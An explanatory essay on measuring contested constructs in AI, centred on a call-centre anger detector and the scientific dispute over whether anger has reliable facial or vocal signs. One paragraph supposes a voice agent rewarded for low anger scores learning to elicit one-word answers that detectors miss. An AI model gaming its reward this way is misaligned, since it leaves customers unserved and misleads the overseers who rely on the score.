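# Building AI when the target construct is scientifically contested

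## What does it mean for an AI system's target to be scientifically contested?

A construct is a property that people cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. Examples include anger, wellbeing, personality and harm. A construct is scientifically contested when competent researchers hold rival definitions or theories of it and no agreed test has settled which is right. Developers now build many AI systems around such constructs. Building a system requires a working definition, so somebody on the project picks one, often without noticing, and it ends up in a labelling guide or scoring rule that few outsiders read.

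A company might run software over its call-centre recordings to flag the calls in which the customer was angry. Supervisors would then listen to the flagged calls and skip the rest. Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) studied a similar task in *Does the Voice Matter?*, testing whether AI models can detect frustration in recordings of follow-up calls that an automated voice agent made to eye patients.

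### Constructs, proxies and measurement error

In the call centre, anger is the construct, and loudness is a proxy, an observable property that stands in for it. The operationalization is the whole procedure that turns a recording into a flag, from the instructions for labelling the training calls to the cut-off above which a call counts as angry.

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, trace many of the harms blamed on biased algorithms to a mismatch between a construct and its operationalization. In one of their examples, software used in American health care chose patients for extra support by predicting their future costs as a proxy for their need for care. Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs understated their needs. In one such system, they made up only 18% of the patients selected.

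The simplest measurement model is one line:

observed score = latent value + error

Here the latent value is how angry the caller is, the observed score is what one listener writes down, and the error is the difference between the two. Jacobs and Wallach introduce the model with the example of measuring a person's height with a ruler. If the errors are small and average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. The model also assumes that there is one true quantity and that it influences the readings.

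Each assumption can fail for anger. Suppose a caller's anger is 3 on a ten-point scale, but the caller is hard of hearing and talks loudly, so every listener adds four points for volume, and individual ratings scatter around 7 with a standard deviation of 2. The average of 100 listeners' ratings will be close to 7, with a standard error of only 0.2. Hiring another 900 listeners would make the company more certain of the wrong number. Errors can also depend on who the person is. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more.

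The assumption that there is one true quantity matters most when the construct is contested. Everyone agrees that a person has a height, but some emotion scientists doubt that anger is a single kind of state with its own characteristic signs. If they are right, the listeners' average does not converge on any real quantity in the caller.

### From a word to a score

Political scientists faced this problem early because they wanted to score countries on democracy but could not agree on what democracy was. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, set out four levels for getting from a concept to a numerical score, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted them for evaluating generative AI.

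The top level is the background concept, which covers all the meanings people attach to a word. For anger, these include shouting, cold resentment, irritation with a menu system and indignation at an unfair bill. The second level is the systematized concept, which gives one explicit definition and says which observable signs count. The company might define anger as "displeasure that the caller directs at the company or its agent" and list insults, blame, threats to leave and a hardened tone as the signs. The third level is the measurement instrument, which includes the written guidelines, the people who apply them, the classifier, and the rule for combining several judgements into one. The bottom level is the measurements, such as a score of 0.83 for a particular call.

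Adcock and Collier apply validity only to the lower levels, where a score is valid if it captures the systematized concept. They want researchers to argue separately about whether the definition itself is sensible, such as the company's definition of anger. Researchers have more to argue about with "democracy," which has many accepted definitions, than with "triangle," which has one.

Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. Two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, define a stereotype broadly and then rely on crowdworkers, who have to use their own judgment on questions such as whether a factually true generalization about a group counts. The call centre would repeat the mistake if it asked listeners only "Is this caller angry?" Listeners may disagree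 about whether sarcasm counts as anger, and a majority vote would hide the disagreement. The labels would still depend on a definition of anger, but an unwritten one that consists of the listeners' habits.

Systematization can also happen in a single step of data processing. To compare their patients with actors, Michael and colleagues took a standard set of acted recordings and sorted its emotion categories into two groups. They labeled anger and frustration "frustrated" and everything else, including sadness and fear, "not frustrated". That is a reasonable choice for deciding which patients need attention, but a psychologist who regards anger and frustration as different states would have built a different test.

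### Reliability, and how raters can agree on the wrong thing

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher whose effectiveness score, computed from pupils' test results, rose from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. Teachers rarely change that much in a year, so the score was probably unreliable.

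For labels that people assign, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which *WordNet-feelings* (2018), a project that sorted English words for feelings, credits to a 1960 paper by Jacob Cohen:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two listeners each flag 100 of 1,000 calls as angry. They flag 80 of the same calls and neither flags 880, so they agree on 96%. But two people who each flagged a tenth of the calls at random would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.78. One pair of listeners in the patient study reached the same kappa with raw agreement of only 89%, because about half the turns in that sample were frustrated, which puts chance agreement near 50%.

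Published agreement on emotion labels varies widely. Three annotators reached 0.94 on anger in the Nepali Reddit posts of *NepEMO* (2025), measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters. Agreement was about 0.86 in *Human-Guided Reasoning with Large Language Models for Vietnamese Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), where the labels were angry, calm and panic. The six judges of *WordNet-feelings* chose from ten categories and reached 0.49. In the patient study, the three pairs of listeners scored between 0.67 and 0.78. Those listeners could also mark a turn inconclusive, and the calculation leaves out such judgements, which raises the scores slightly. By convention, anything above 0.6 counts as substantial agreement.

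None of these numbers measures whether the label means what its name suggests. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 callers really are angry, and that 40 of them shout while 60 go quiet. Another 60 callers shout because the line is bad. If both listeners flag anyone who shouts, they flag the same 100 calls and their kappa is 1. Yet 60 of their flags are wrong, and they miss 60 angry callers. Kappa between their label and actual anger is 0.33. A classifier trained on these labels could still score 100% on a test set labelled by the same two people.

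Ordinary quality control can push a project in this direction. *What About Emotions?* (2025), which labelled emotions in app reviews, required a kappa of at least 0.60 between every pair of annotators and held a meeting after each round to discuss disagreements and refine the guidelines. *ShEMO* (2019), a collection of Persian emotional speech, reported a kappa of 0.64 and discarded utterances with low reliability. Both are sensible steps towards reliability, but they favour rules that people can apply in the same way, and "flag raised voices" is easier to apply consistently than "flag anger". Discarding unclear cases also makes the collection less like real calls, which will include them.

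### Kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is meant to capture. The terminology is inconsistent. Adcock and Collier counted 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity", and Newton and Shaw (2015), in *Disagreement over the best way to use the word 'validity'*, found that specialists still disagreed about how to use the word itself. Jacobs and Wallach treat the main kinds of validity as different sorts of evidence about whether a measurement captures its construct, which they regard as a matter of degree.

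| Kind of validity | What it asks | A check on the anger software |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | A supervisor plays twenty flagged calls |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Look for quiet anger in the guidelines |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Compare flags with what callers report afterwards |
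| Discriminant | Do the scores stay apart from things that are not the construct? | Test whether flags merely track volume or accent |
| Predictive | Do the scores forecast related events outside the measure? | See whether flagged callers cancel more often |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? | Watch whether agents start avoiding difficult callers |

In the patient study, a discriminant check showed that the models were responding partly to the length of a turn. Three models read transcripts of 150 patient turns. The share of turns labelled frustrated differed between short and long turns by 39 percentage points in the listeners' labels and by 51 to 88 points in the models' predictions. A classifier given only the number of words reached about 58% accuracy on a sample where guessing gives 50%. In a larger sample of 30 calls, five models reading transcripts caught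 only 3 or 4 of the 39 one-word answers that listeners had labelled frustrated.

Convergent checks can mislead if both measures share the same flaw. For example, two anger detectors that both respond to volume will agree with each other.

A more basic problem is that measures of a contested construct are hard to validate. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) revisit an argument that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl made in 1955. Researchers cannot observe a construct directly, so they validate a measure against a "nomological network", the web of relationships that theory predicts between the construct and other things. If anger makes people interrupt more, a good anger score should rise with interruptions. But when the theory is weak, a prediction may fail because the theory is wrong rather than the measure. Most of the checks in the table depend on some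 theory of anger, which is what the experts dispute.

### Three disputes that sound alike

A company bills a customer twice. The customer says "Fine, thank you" in a flat voice, and the software clears the call, but three people object.

An engineer points out that the company's own definition counts a cold tone, and the model missed it. This is a dispute over the instrument, and a batch of well-labelled calls would settle it. In the patient study, one model working from the audio caught 23 of the 39 frustrated one-word answers when prompted to attend to how the patient spoke, but only 4 with a general prompt. The first prompt also produced 77 false alarms among 278 calm one-word answers, so neither prompt is simply better, but everyone can see how each performs.

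An emotion researcher doubts that a flat voice is evidence of anger, or that anger has any reliable vocal sign. This is a dispute over the scientific theory. Experiments on people might help resolve it, but more labelled calls will not, because the researcher questions what the labels refer to.

A union representative says that the company should not count justified complaints and abuse in the same total, especially if agents' bonuses depend on it. This dispute is over values, because the representative may accept everything the other two say about voices and still object.

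All three complaints reach the company as "the anger score is wrong", which is one reason people confuse them. A useful test is to ask what would lead each person to drop the complaint. Existing frameworks help only partly, because they mostly distinguish only between the concept and the instrument. Jacobs and Wallach call disagreements about how to operationalize a shared understanding disagreements about measurement, and they call disagreements between different understandings disagreements about values. That works for fairness, their main subject, where the parties differ over which kinds of unequal treatment matter. It works less well for anger, because two researchers can use the word for the same purpose and share every relevant value while holding incompatible theories of what anger is.

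### Gallie's essentially contested concepts

Writers on AI often describe disputed terms as "essentially contested". The phrase comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, and he meant something narrower than "much disputed". Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagines a sport with no points and no judges, in which each team plays in its own style and each set of supporters insists that its team plays the game best. His real examples are art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life. He gives seven conditions:

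1. The concept is appraisive: to apply it is to credit a valued achievement.
2. The achievement is internally complex.
3. People can describe it in rival ways that rank its parts differently.
4. It is open, so that new circumstances may change it in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the concept, and uses the concept against theirs.
6. All parties trace the concept to an original exemplar whose authority they accept.
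7. It is plausible that their continuing competition sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement better than agreement would.

The last two conditions are meant to distinguish a real contest from confusion caused by people using one word for two things. Commentators have often played down the exemplar, but *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism* (Evnine, 2014) makes it the key to the whole account.

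"Good service" fits this list fairly well, though the exemplar is doubtful. Managers use it as praise. It combines speed, courtesy and fixing the problem, and people rank these differently and know that others disagree. "Anger" fails the first condition, because calling a customer angry doesn't credit the customer with an achievement. Gallie contrasts essentially contested concepts with scientific hypotheses. Scientists have acknowledged, if imperfect, methods for deciding between rival theories, and most theories eventually suffer what he calls a "knock-out", which essentially contested concepts never do. His account therefore describes disputes over values rather than instruments, and it applies to scientific disputes only where the scientific term implies a value judgment.

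Some current writers require less than Gallie did before applying the label. Jacobs and Wallach apply it to fairness, which fits well, but also to race and gender, on the ground that these have several context-dependent meanings.

Developers should expect that evidence might settle some disputes about a target construct but not others. *When I say essentially contested concept* (2026), an essay on medical education, argues that the field's long search for consensus definitions is largely misdirected. That is fair advice for a concept that meets Gallie's conditions, but it would be premature for theories of anger, since an experiment might still refute one of them. Other terms fall between these cases. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds that "artificial general intelligence" meets several of Gallie's conditions, leaves the exemplar undecided,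 and predicts that evidence about what systems can do will not end the argument by itself. Wellbeing and harm are also mixed cases, because both terms are evaluative but also depend on facts about people that researchers can study.

### Four places where a definition enters a system

The most familiar way a contested construct enters an AI system is through its training labels. When Michael and colleagues extended their study from 6 calls to 30, one annotator alone labelled all 564 turns in the added calls, so the frustration labels for those turns reflect one person's judgement. The researchers report this as a limitation. A model trained on such labels learns how the annotator judged frustration as well as how the patients sounded.

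A definition can also enter through a reward or a rubric. A reward is the number that training pushes a model to raise, and a rubric is a set of written criteria that a person or another model uses to mark an output. Suppose the call centre replaces its staff with a voice agent and trains it to keep the anger score low. The agent might learn to solve problems, but if the score comes from transcripts, it might equally learn to ask questions that invite one-word answers, since transcript-based detectors almost never flag them. Dell and Rambachan observe that a researcher can now ask a model for many rubrics for a single concept, each plausible and each drawing the concept's boundary in a slightly different place. Picking one of these rubrics therefore means picking a construct, though the researcher may think of it as a choice of wording.

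Evaluating a system on a benchmark introduces another definition of the target. In the acted recordings commonly used as a benchmark for speech emotion, 13% of utterances are one or two words long, compared with about 59% in the real patient calls. A detector can do well on the benchmark but fail on real calls, because in the benchmark "frustration" means how actors sound when they speak in full sentences.

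The remaining way to set a definition is through company policy or law. The documentation for COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This excludes people who reoffend without being arrested and includes people arrested by mistake. In the call centre, a bonus rule might penalize any agent with more than five angry calls a month. Contracts can work the same way. Aguilera Briones discusses agreements under which commercial rights change once a system qualifies as artificial general intelligence, so whoever sets the definition also determines when the rights change.

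These four definitions need not match. The call centre could use the word "anger" for all of them while training on labels from listeners who respond to volume, rewarding its agent for calm transcripts, testing on actors and basing bonuses on the resulting flags. Some definitions are also harder to change than others. A team can rewrite a labelling guide in a week, but changing a bonus rule requires negotiation, and only a legislature can change a statute.

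## What do emotion scientists disagree about, and what does the evidence show?

The emotion researcher who doubted that a flat voice was evidence of anger was taking a side in a long-running dispute in psychology. Researchers agree that people get angry, but disagree about whether episodes of anger share a mechanism that produces characteristic signs in the face, body and brain, or whether people learn to group very different episodes under one word. Most of the experiments study faces rather than voices, so they apply only indirectly to the call centre.

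### Four accounts of anger

Basic emotion theory is the view that some emotions are evolved, distinct kinds. Its proponents see anger as a quick, coordinated response that natural selection preserved because it helped our ancestors deal with threats. *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2023), a review sympathetic to both sides, lists what these theorists expect a basic emotion to have in common across people: typical triggers, bodily changes, brain circuits, expressions and behaviour. Theorists emphasize different items on this list. Paul Ekman, who photographed people in Papua New Guinea in the 1960s, built his case on the face, where the anger pattern is roughly furrowed brows, wide eyes and tightened lips. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp built his on circuits deep in the mammalian brain, including one for rage. Dacher Keltner and his colleagues now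 propose distinctive expressions for more than 20 emotions and include the voice and the body. All of them expect variation around a core pattern, so they don't expect every angry person to scowl. They attribute larger departures to separate influences such as good manners or an effort to stay calm.

The theory of constructed emotion, which Lisa Feldman Barrett developed partly from James Russell's work, starts from the brain's job of regulating the body. People are always in some state of "core affect", which varies in pleasantness and arousal (Dreisbach, 2022, *Using the theory of constructed emotion*). An emotion arises when the brain makes sense of such sensations with concepts learned from experience and from other people, according to *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (2026). A pounding heart might become anger at a badly parked car or anxiety before an exam. Gendron, Hoemann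 and colleagues (2020) add in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* that instances of anger resemble each other in their goal, and that the goal changes with the situation. In a negotiation it may be to win, and under threat it may be to look powerful. A scowl could serve one of these goals and a smile the other. Constructionists therefore expect anger to have no facial, bodily or neural fingerprint, and emotions to differ between cultures that teach different concepts.

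Appraisal theorists explain emotions mainly by how a person judges events. For Klaus Scherer, anger might be the response to judging that something has blocked a goal and that somebody is to blame. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019) propose in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* that particular judgements directly produce particular elements of an expression. A lowered brow might then reflect the judgement that there is an obstacle rather than the anger itself, which would explain why people also frown over hard sums.

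Alan Cowen and Keltner's semantic space theory is the newest of the four. Its proponents collect reports or recordings of dozens of emotions and use statistics to work out how many independent dimensions the data contain. They treat anger as a region with blurred edges in the space these dimensions form, so a person's state can lie between anger and fear.

| Theory | An instance of anger | Face | Body and brain | Cultures |
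|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic emotion | An evolved response to a particular kind of threat or obstacle | A core pattern, sometimes masked | Characteristic changes and circuits | The same core, with local accents |
| Constructed emotion | Bodily feeling that the brain categorizes as anger | Whatever suits the situation | No shared fingerprint | Differences that follow learned concepts |
| Appraisal | The result of several judgements about an event | One movement per judgement | Changes that follow each judgement | Similar links, different judgements |
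| Semantic space | A point in a space of many dimensions | Many graded patterns | Many graded patterns | Similar meanings, different intensity |

### How often angry people scowl

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), written by five scientists from different theoretical traditions, is the most thorough review of the facial evidence. It covers more than 1,000 findings, according to *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report* from the Association for Psychological Science, whose journal published the review.

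The reviewers asked how often people make the predicted face when they have the emotion (consistency) and how rarely they make it otherwise (specificity). They called consistency "reliability", but that word already has another meaning here. An observer needs both consistency and specificity to infer anger from a scowl. The reviewers used criteria from earlier work by Jonathan Haidt and Keltner, which rate consistency of 70% or more as strong, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

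People's spontaneous facial expressions were only weakly consistent with their emotions. Barrett said in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019) that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. A later meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols pooled 76 studies of six emotions, with 4,487 participants. The predicted expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, and the correlation between expression and emotion averaged 0.31 in the studies that measured it.

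Specificity was mostly unknown, because few researchers had reported how often people scowl when they are not angry. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the missing data. The study used 604 photographs from two books by Howard Schatz, who had given well-known actors detailed scenes to play. In one scene, a biker leaves a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. The researchers asked 839 people to rate the written scenes for 13 emotions, without seeing the photographs, and assigned each scene to its highest-rated emotion. Three trained coders recorded which facial muscles each actor had moved.

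The team then scored how closely each face matched the predicted pattern:

match = 2 × movements in common / total movements in both

If the predicted scowl has four movements and the actor's face has six, and they share two, the match is 2 × 2 / 10, or 0.4. Most emotions had a median match below 0.4. Only fear (0.44), happiness (0.50) and surprise (0.44) reached moderate levels of both consistency and specificity. Awe scored 0.63 for consistency, but it had only two scenes.

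Le Mau and colleagues report that the actors scowled in about 30% of the scenes in which they portrayed anger, and that half of all scowls accompanied other emotions. These round figures give a rough estimate of how often they scowled in the other scenes. Thirty per cent of the 128 anger scenes is about 38 scowls, and another 38 among the remaining 476 scenes is a rate of 8%. A scowl is therefore evidence of anger, since it was nearly four times as common in anger scenes as in the others. But if 100 people in a crowd of 1,000 were angry, and people scowled as often as the actors did, 30 angry people and 72 others would scowl. An observer who read every scowl as anger would be wrong about roughly 70% of the scowls and would miss 70 angry people.

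Photographs of actors are an unusual sample. Schatz was making a book, and he and the actors may have found an obvious scowl dull. Still images also leave out movement. Many of the scenes, especially the most intense ones, evoked several emotions at once, and false alarms were more common for the most intense scenes. However, the 30% figure is close to what other researchers found for spontaneous faces, so it is harder to dismiss as a quirk of the book.

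Basic emotion theorists reply that the overall result favours them. Zachary Witkower, Nicholas Rule and Jessica Tracy answered the meta-analysis in 2023 with a comment entitled "Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals". An average correlation of 0.31 across dozens of studies is hard to attribute to chance, and a theory that treated expressions as arbitrary would not predict it. Barrett and colleagues also accept that people scowl in anger more often than chance would produce, but they deny that it happens often enough to diagnose anger from a face. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how strong the link between emotion and expression must be for basic emotion theory to hold. If other processes can mask the core expression most of the time, the theory is compatible with a low correlation as well as a high one, so the size of the correlation is a weak test of it.

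### How the method shapes the result

Studies in which people judge others' faces have produced far higher numbers, largely because of how researchers asked the question. In the usual experiment, people look at a photograph of a posed face and pick an emotion word from a short list, a method called forced choice. Of 87 studies in a 2002 meta-analysis, 83 used this method alone. Average agreement with the expected answer ranged from 72% to 93% across the six emotions when judges and posers shared a culture, and from 58% to 88% when they did not.

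People agree less about which emotion a face shows when they can use any word they like than when they must choose from a list. In a study of five language groups that Barrett and colleagues describe, the most common emotion label for each face accounted for 25% to 49% of answers. Someone who thinks a scowling man looks confused or hungry can say so, but would probably pick "angry" from a list of six emotions. A list also lets people reach other answers by elimination. Gendron and colleagues cite experiments in which forced choice made even invented emotions and made-up vocal sounds look universal.

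Free labelling also has weaknesses. Researchers have to decide whether "upset" or "grumbling" counts as anger, and speakers of a language with few emotion words will show low agreement whatever they see. Forced choice probably overstates how much people agree, and free labelling may understate it.

Whether the face is posed matters at least as much. Researchers asked students to pose emotions in two studies, one in Canada and Gabon and the other in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States. The poses for anger, fear and surprise matched moderately to strongly across countries. The same people might have looked quite different in a real quarrel. Barrett and colleagues suggest that poses show people's beliefs about expressions, which they learn from films and picture books. The acted recordings that developers use to test speech systems may have the same problem.

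Emotions and expressions match less consistently in real settings. Researchers filmed judo fighters just after they had won, and only 8 of 55 in one study and 25 of 119 in another gave the full smile that crinkles the eyes, supposedly the mark of real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. In a study of ordinary family conflicts, such as arguments over homework, children raised their voices 42% of the time and whined 21% of the time, but scowled only 16% of the time. That result gives some support to inferring emotion from recorded calls, though a raised voice can also mean excitement or a bad connection.

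Researchers' expectations can also affect how they label expressions. In a 1983 experiment, a team gave babies a biscuit and then took it away, saw them scowl, and concluded that seven-month-olds express anger. Members of the same research programme later decided that the same movements were signs of general distress. The original team had assumed that losing a biscuit causes anger and interpreted the babies' faces accordingly.

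### The Hadza and other small-scale societies

If natural selection gave humans an anger face, people with little exposure to Western media should make it and recognize it. Until 2008, the evidence that they recognize it came largely from four groups of people, described in three publications by Ekman and his collaborators around 1970, and almost all of it came from forced-choice tasks. Ekman also filmed Fore people in Papua New Guinea posing emotions from short stories. American students correctly identified the posed anger 51% of the time, happiness 73% and fear 18%, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

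Later studies have given more varied results. The textbook chapter *Chapter 9: Anger* describes an experiment by Carlos Crivelli, James Russell and colleagues in which 91% of Spaniards but only 7% of Trobriand Islanders, from Papua New Guinea, chose the scowl as the angry face. More of the islanders (30%) chose the wide-eyed gasp that Western psychologists associate with fear.

Gendron and colleagues worked with the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who still got most of their food by hunting and gathering. In one experiment, 43 Hadza adults and 45 Americans described six posed faces in their own words. The Americans gave the expected emotion 73% of the time and the Hadza 24%. About half of the Hadza answers mentioned an action, such as crying or looking, compared with 6% of the American answers.

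The result for anger is less one-sided than those averages suggest. Sixty-five per cent of the Hadza participants called the scowl angry, almost as many as the 69% of Americans who did. But the Hadza participants used the word less specifically. They also applied it to the pout, the gasp and the wrinkled nose, and the scowl accounted for fewer than half of its roughly 60 uses. People in Hadza society may express anger in many ways, or they may use the word broadly because their language has few other words for mental states. The researchers found only 21 clear terms for mental states in a Hadza dictionary.

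In a second experiment, participants did not have to find words. Fifty-four Hadza adults heard a short story about an emotional event and chose between two faces, so guessing would be right half the time. When one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant, they picked the expected one an estimated 77% to 80% of the time. When the two faces were equally unpleasant and intense, the estimate fell to 64%, compared with 87% for Americans. For the scowl alone it was 61%, and for Hadza participants with no schooling and poor Swahili it was 58%, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing.

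Gendron and colleagues conclude that people everywhere can tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones and learn the finer distinctions from their culture. The experiments are good evidence against a strong form of basic emotion theory in which the scowl is an unmistakable signal. They are weaker evidence about a modest form, because the sample was small and the experiments used still photographs of people posing in a Western culture. They also tested how people read faces, whereas the evolutionary claim is about how faces move spontaneously during emotional episodes. In 2019 Barrett and colleagues could not find a single study that had systematically measured those movements in a remote society.

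### What 45,231 reaction videos add

The largest body of evidence on the other side comes from Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. They recorded 45,231 reactions to 2,185 short videos of events such as births, accidents and practical jokes. The viewers watched at home in front of a webcam and reported what they felt by choosing from 34 emotions. Human raters and neural networks then described the viewers' faces.

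Cowen worked at Hume AI, which sells AI tools for interpreting emotional expression and so has a commercial interest in the result. Other members of the team worked at Hume AI or Google Research. Barrett co-wrote the 2019 review, the actors study and the Hadza study, so much of the best-known evidence against basic emotion theory comes from a founder of the rival theory.

The English-language and Japanese reports of emotion shared at least 21 dimensions, and facial expressions predicted at least 12 of them. One American's recorded reaction to a video predicted the average feeling it produced in other Americans with a correlation of 0.26. The figure for Japan was 0.14. When the researchers averaged reactions over many viewers, the estimated correlations rose to 0.70 for Americans and 0.80 for Japan.

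Averaging helps because individual quirks cancel out. If a single reaction captures a share *s* of the variation in the group's average expression, the average of *N* reactions captures

N × s / (N × s + 1 − s)

For Americans *s* was 0.145, so averaging 20 reactions captures 77% of the variation and averaging 100 captures 94%. For Japanese viewers *s* was 0.031, and averaging 20 reactions captures only 39%. A film studio could use such averages to learn which scenes amuse audiences, but someone who wants to know whether a particular caller is angry has no such average to use. The researchers found that most of the link between face and feeling was personal, in that people's own faces predicted their self-reports better than strangers' faces did. But they could not tell how accurately one person could be read, because they did not know how reliable the self-reports were.

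A statistical model that learned from American faces failed on Japanese ones, with a correlation of 0.01. When the researchers rescaled the measurements within each country to account for Japanese viewers moving their faces less, the correlation rose to 0.67. In their view, the same movements mean much the same thing in both countries and differ mainly in strength, as basic emotion theory and semantic space theory predict.

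Constructionists have some good answers. Only 61 Japanese people took part, and the figure of 0.80 is an estimate of what a large sample would show. Japan, Europe and North America also share many films and television programmes, so their people may have learned similar expressions, as Cowen and colleagues acknowledge. Cowen and colleagues told viewers to use their faces expressively so that others could understand their feelings, which makes the task somewhat like posing. The main statistical method cannot count patterns found in only one of the two groups it compares. But none of this explains the jump from 0.01 to 0.67, which is better evidence for shared meaning than anything in the older forced-choice studies.

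Cowen and colleagues write that their results do not support versions of the classic theory in which emotions form separate clusters or a face is diagnostic of a feeling. They also could not separate anger from sadness by the face, because the two fell on a single dimension. They count that against Barrett and Russell, because anger and sadness are supposed to differ in arousal and the difference should show in the face. The finding also fits poorly with Ekman's view that each of the two has its own expression.

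### Bodies and brains

Researchers have spent decades looking for a bodily sign of anger in general and have not found one. An angry person's blood pressure may rise, fall or stay the same. In their 2023 review, van Heijst and colleagues report that nobody has found a specific pattern for anger as a whole in the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate and sweating. Some studies do find patterns for narrower kinds of anger, such as anger that makes a person withdraw and anger in self-defence. Basic emotion theorists can take this result to mean that "anger" covers several basic responses, while constructionists can take it as support for their prediction that the body prepares for the particular situation.

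A meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies by constructionists found no single region specific to fear, disgust, anger or sadness, and basic emotion theorists have since stopped looking for one. Their own meta-analyses instead suggest distinct but overlapping patterns across several regions. *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory* (Gündem, Potočnik and colleagues, 2022), which Barrett co-authored, argues that the emotion categories share a neural basis for affect. Panksepp's evidence from animals concerns circuits that drive behaviour such as attack. A constructionist can accept that these circuits exist and still deny that activity in them amounts to the human experience of anger.

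Computer analysis has not settled the matter, partly because analysts have to decide what to look for. One approach is to give each scan a label such as "anger" or "fear", usually based on what the volunteers reported or what the experimenter intended them to feel, and train a classifier to predict the labels. The classifier may do better than chance, but this method cannot reveal that the categories were wrong. Researchers have also found patterns that separate emotions within one study, then failed to find the same patterns in the next. The other approach is to let an algorithm group the data without labels and see whether anything like anger emerges. Even this approach, which seems more neutral, requires the analyst to choose the measure of similarity and the number of groups.

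Le Mau and colleagues used both approaches on the actors' faces. When they grouped the scenes by their full emotional profiles, and chose the grouping in which the faces were most alike, they got 80 clusters. Thirty-four of these had at least moderate consistency, and only one resembled the predicted face for a single basic emotion, fear. They interpreted this as support for the idea that expressions suit situations. But 10 of the 12 most consistent clusters held only two to four photographs, and a procedure that searches for consistent groups will find some small ones by chance. The clusters would be more convincing if they also predicted the faces of other actors in similar scenes.

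The evidence for constructionism also has gaps. Van Heijst and colleagues knew of no study that had tested the theory on infants, although it makes strong claims about how children learn emotions. They also describe an experiment in which American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in Japan, Thailand or Germany but not in the United States. Giving them names for the categories did not help, although words are central to the theory. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding of emotion* (2024) adds that scientists know too little about the relevant brain processes to observe an emotion being constructed, so the theory's supporters have relied heavily on studies of what emotion words mean.

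### Two theories, or two subjects?

The two camps may be talking past each other. Van Heijst and colleagues argued this in 2023 using four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked of any behaviour: how it works, how it develops in a lifetime, what it is good for and how it evolved. They concluded that basic emotion theorists mainly ask how emotions evolved, while constructionists mainly ask how they work. Both camps nearly agree on what emotions are good for, which is guiding people and animals towards actions that help them survive.

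After Barrett and 15 colleagues objected, van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025) restated the proposal with explicit definitions in *Beyond Right and Wrong*. They define emotion as the body's regulatory response to an external event, and feeling as the mental representation of the changes that response causes. Under these definitions, basic emotion theory is mainly about emotion and the theory of constructed emotion is mainly about feeling, so both could be right. Their example is the smile. Drawing back the lips seems to signal submission or appeasement in tense encounters across many primate species, including humans, even though people smile with all sorts of feelings.

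The distinction between behaviour and experience is useful, particularly for anyone building a system. A company may want to know whether a caller is about to shout at an agent, which is a question about behaviour. If it wants to know whether the caller feels wronged, which is a question about experience, it might do better to ask the caller.

But the proposal does not settle the dispute. According to the 2023 review itself, most research in both camps is about how emotions work, so the two compete on at least one of Tinbergen's questions. They also make incompatible predictions about the bodily response. Basic emotion theorists expect episodes of anger to have a characteristic core, and constructionists expect them not to. Calling the response "emotion" and the experience "feeling" does not resolve that disagreement. Barrett and her co-authors titled their objection "The theory of constructed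 emotion: More than a feeling", which suggests that they do not accept limiting their theory to feelings.

### What both camps accept, and what would divide them

Basic emotion theorists and constructed emotion theorists now agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Keltner has written that no set of facial or vocal cues corresponds one-to-one with any emotion, and Barrett accepts that faces carry information. Both sides expect angry people to differ in how they look, and accept that people scowl in anger more than chance would predict. They also agree that evolution shaped the capacity for emotion and that culture affects how people show it. They still disagree about why emotional responses vary. Basic emotion theorists think each emotion has a core response that other processes alter. Constructed emotion theorists think there is no core response, and that responses vary because the brain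 fits them to the situation.

To distinguish between these views, researchers would have to record real episodes of anger in several kinds of situation, such as insults, broken machinery, unfair treatment of a friend and hard bargaining. They would need to follow the same people alone and in company, measure face, voice and body together, and include at least one community with little exposure to Western media.

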